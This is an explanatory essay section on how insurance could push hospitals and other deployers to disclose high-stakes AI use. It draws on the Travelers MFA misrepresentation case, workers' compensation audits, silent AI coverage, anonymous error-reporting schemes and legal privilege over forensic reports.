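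In an Illinois dispute, an insurer learned of a customer's false answer after a cyberattack. In March 2022 the president of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of a password. Most cyber insurers insist on it, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The company's policy with Travelers began in April. In May criminals attacked the company with ransomware, apparently for the second time in two years, according to Reed Smith (2022), a law firm. Investigators found no multi-factor authentication in place, according to Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestation of Security Controls*.

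In July Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the $1 million policy, saying it would never have issued the policy had it known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). In August the two companies agreed that the policy was void from the beginning, so the manufacturer had no cover under it for the attack or any other loss. Because they settled, the court never decided whether the president had knowingly given a false answer.

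The threat of losing cover is a weak deterrent to lying. A hospital that lies to get the $100 premium saves $1,900 a year and risks losing its $20,000 of cover only when it has a failure, which happens one year in ten. Lying saves money on average unless the insurer catches at least 95 percent of liars who make a claim. Travelers could catch that many because investigators can easily check whether a company uses a second login step. It would be much harder for them to tell how carefully a pharmacist had read a sheet months earlier.

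Insurers therefore also check customers' descriptions of their business before any loss occurs. American insurers that cover workplace injuries set a provisional premium from the payroll and types of job an employer expects, then audit its records after the year ends and adjust the bill. An employer that described its roofers as office clerks owes the extra premium. An AI insurer could likewise audit how many dosing sheets a hospital produced with AI and adjust its premium.

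### AI insurance in 2026

Few insurers ask such questions about AI yet. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the risk from AI agents sits in ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither mention nor price it. The industry calls this silent coverage. An insurer that has not priced AI risk has had no reason to find out how a hospital uses AI. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

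Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Others offer specific AI cover, but the terms are inconsistent. A hospital whose policy excludes AI has nothing to gain from describing its use to the insurer. If the policy doesn't mention AI, a private hospital in England may have to disclose its use of AI for dosing sheets even if the application form has no question about AI, because a prudent insurer would want to know. Its managers may not realise this until the insurer disputes a claim.

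Trout and colleagues think that companies could buy AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would gain from such a market. They want insurers to examine each customer's safeguards and test its AI systems. They also suggest that insurers work with model developers to track how much policyholders use the models, which would give insurers a record similar to the payroll records in a workplace audit. Customers that chose a developer's strictest privacy terms would probably object.

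### Someone else to hold the secret

A hospital might tell an insurer facts that it won't tell the developer, because the insurer has no plans to sell hospital software and can't switch off the model, and the hospital risks losing its cover if it lies. But the insurer can't improve the model, so the developer still needs some of this information.

Suppose the hospital prints 36,000 instruction sheets a year and its pharmacists catch nine errors in ten. The developer's tests show that the model gets a dose wrong on one sheet in 1,000. A third party with all three figures could work out that the model will make about 36 mistakes a year, of which three or four will reach patients. It could tell the developer to test blood thinners and the hospital to check more sheets, without giving either one the other's figures. But if it quoted the developer an exact price for the risk, the developer could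 use its own error rate to work out how many mistakes the pharmacists miss. Using a few broad price bands would hide this better.

*Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations* (Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion, 2026) proposes having an AI system handle disclosure between negotiating parties. Both sides would enter private information, and the system would draft the contract terms without necessarily showing either side what the other had entered. The system would reveal some facts only after both sides had signed, so that nobody could start negotiations just to steal information. This would help a hospital that fears being charged a higher price or a bank that fears being copied. But a hospital that would lie to the developer to get a lower price could also lie to the system.

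Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send reports of errors to registered patient safety organisations. Injured patients generally cannot obtain those reports for a lawsuit, though they can still obtain the hospital's ordinary medical records. If fifty hospitals sent such an organisation reports about AI-written instructions, it could tell the developer which drugs caused trouble without naming a hospital. Pilots have had a similar arrangement since the 1970s, when NASA began collecting their reports of mistakes and removing the names, and the aviation regulator agreed not to use the reports to punish them. Trout and colleagues want the US government to set up an anonymous database of this kind for AI.

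### Findings that nobody writes down

After a serious failure, someone has to establish whether the model, the software around it or the staff caused the harm. The company that pays for the investigation may not want the answer in writing. In 2020, for example, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a forensic report on a theft of their data, rejecting the bank's argument that the report was confidential because its lawyers had commissioned it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, who interviewed more than sixty people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all, which makes it hard for insurers to learn what went wrong.

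Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. The insurer has leverage then because the policyholder wants the money. But a policyholder that has followed the Travelers case knows that it can also lose its cover because of a report. If the policy covers injuries to patients, the insurer pays the damages too, so, like the hospital, it may prefer that nobody writes down that the pharmacists had stopped reading the sheets.

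Since the 1980s, American anaesthetists' Closed Claims Project has studied insurers' malpractice files only after the cases ended, when the findings could no longer change who paid. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths. But malpractice cases can take years, and an AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then.

Insurance could lead deployers to disclose high-stakes uses of AI if they bought cover specifically for AI, if they had enough of it to fear losing it, and if insurers checked their answers before a loss. The greatest obstacle is that one faulty version of a model could fail many customers at once, a risk that also discourages developers from offering higher liability caps. Trout and colleagues, who report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments, advise insurers to exclude, for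 now, losses caused by a failure at the model's developer. An insurer that follows this advice would not have to pay if a new version of a hospital's model started wrongly writing "twice a day", so it would have much less reason to ask how heavily the hospital relies on the model.
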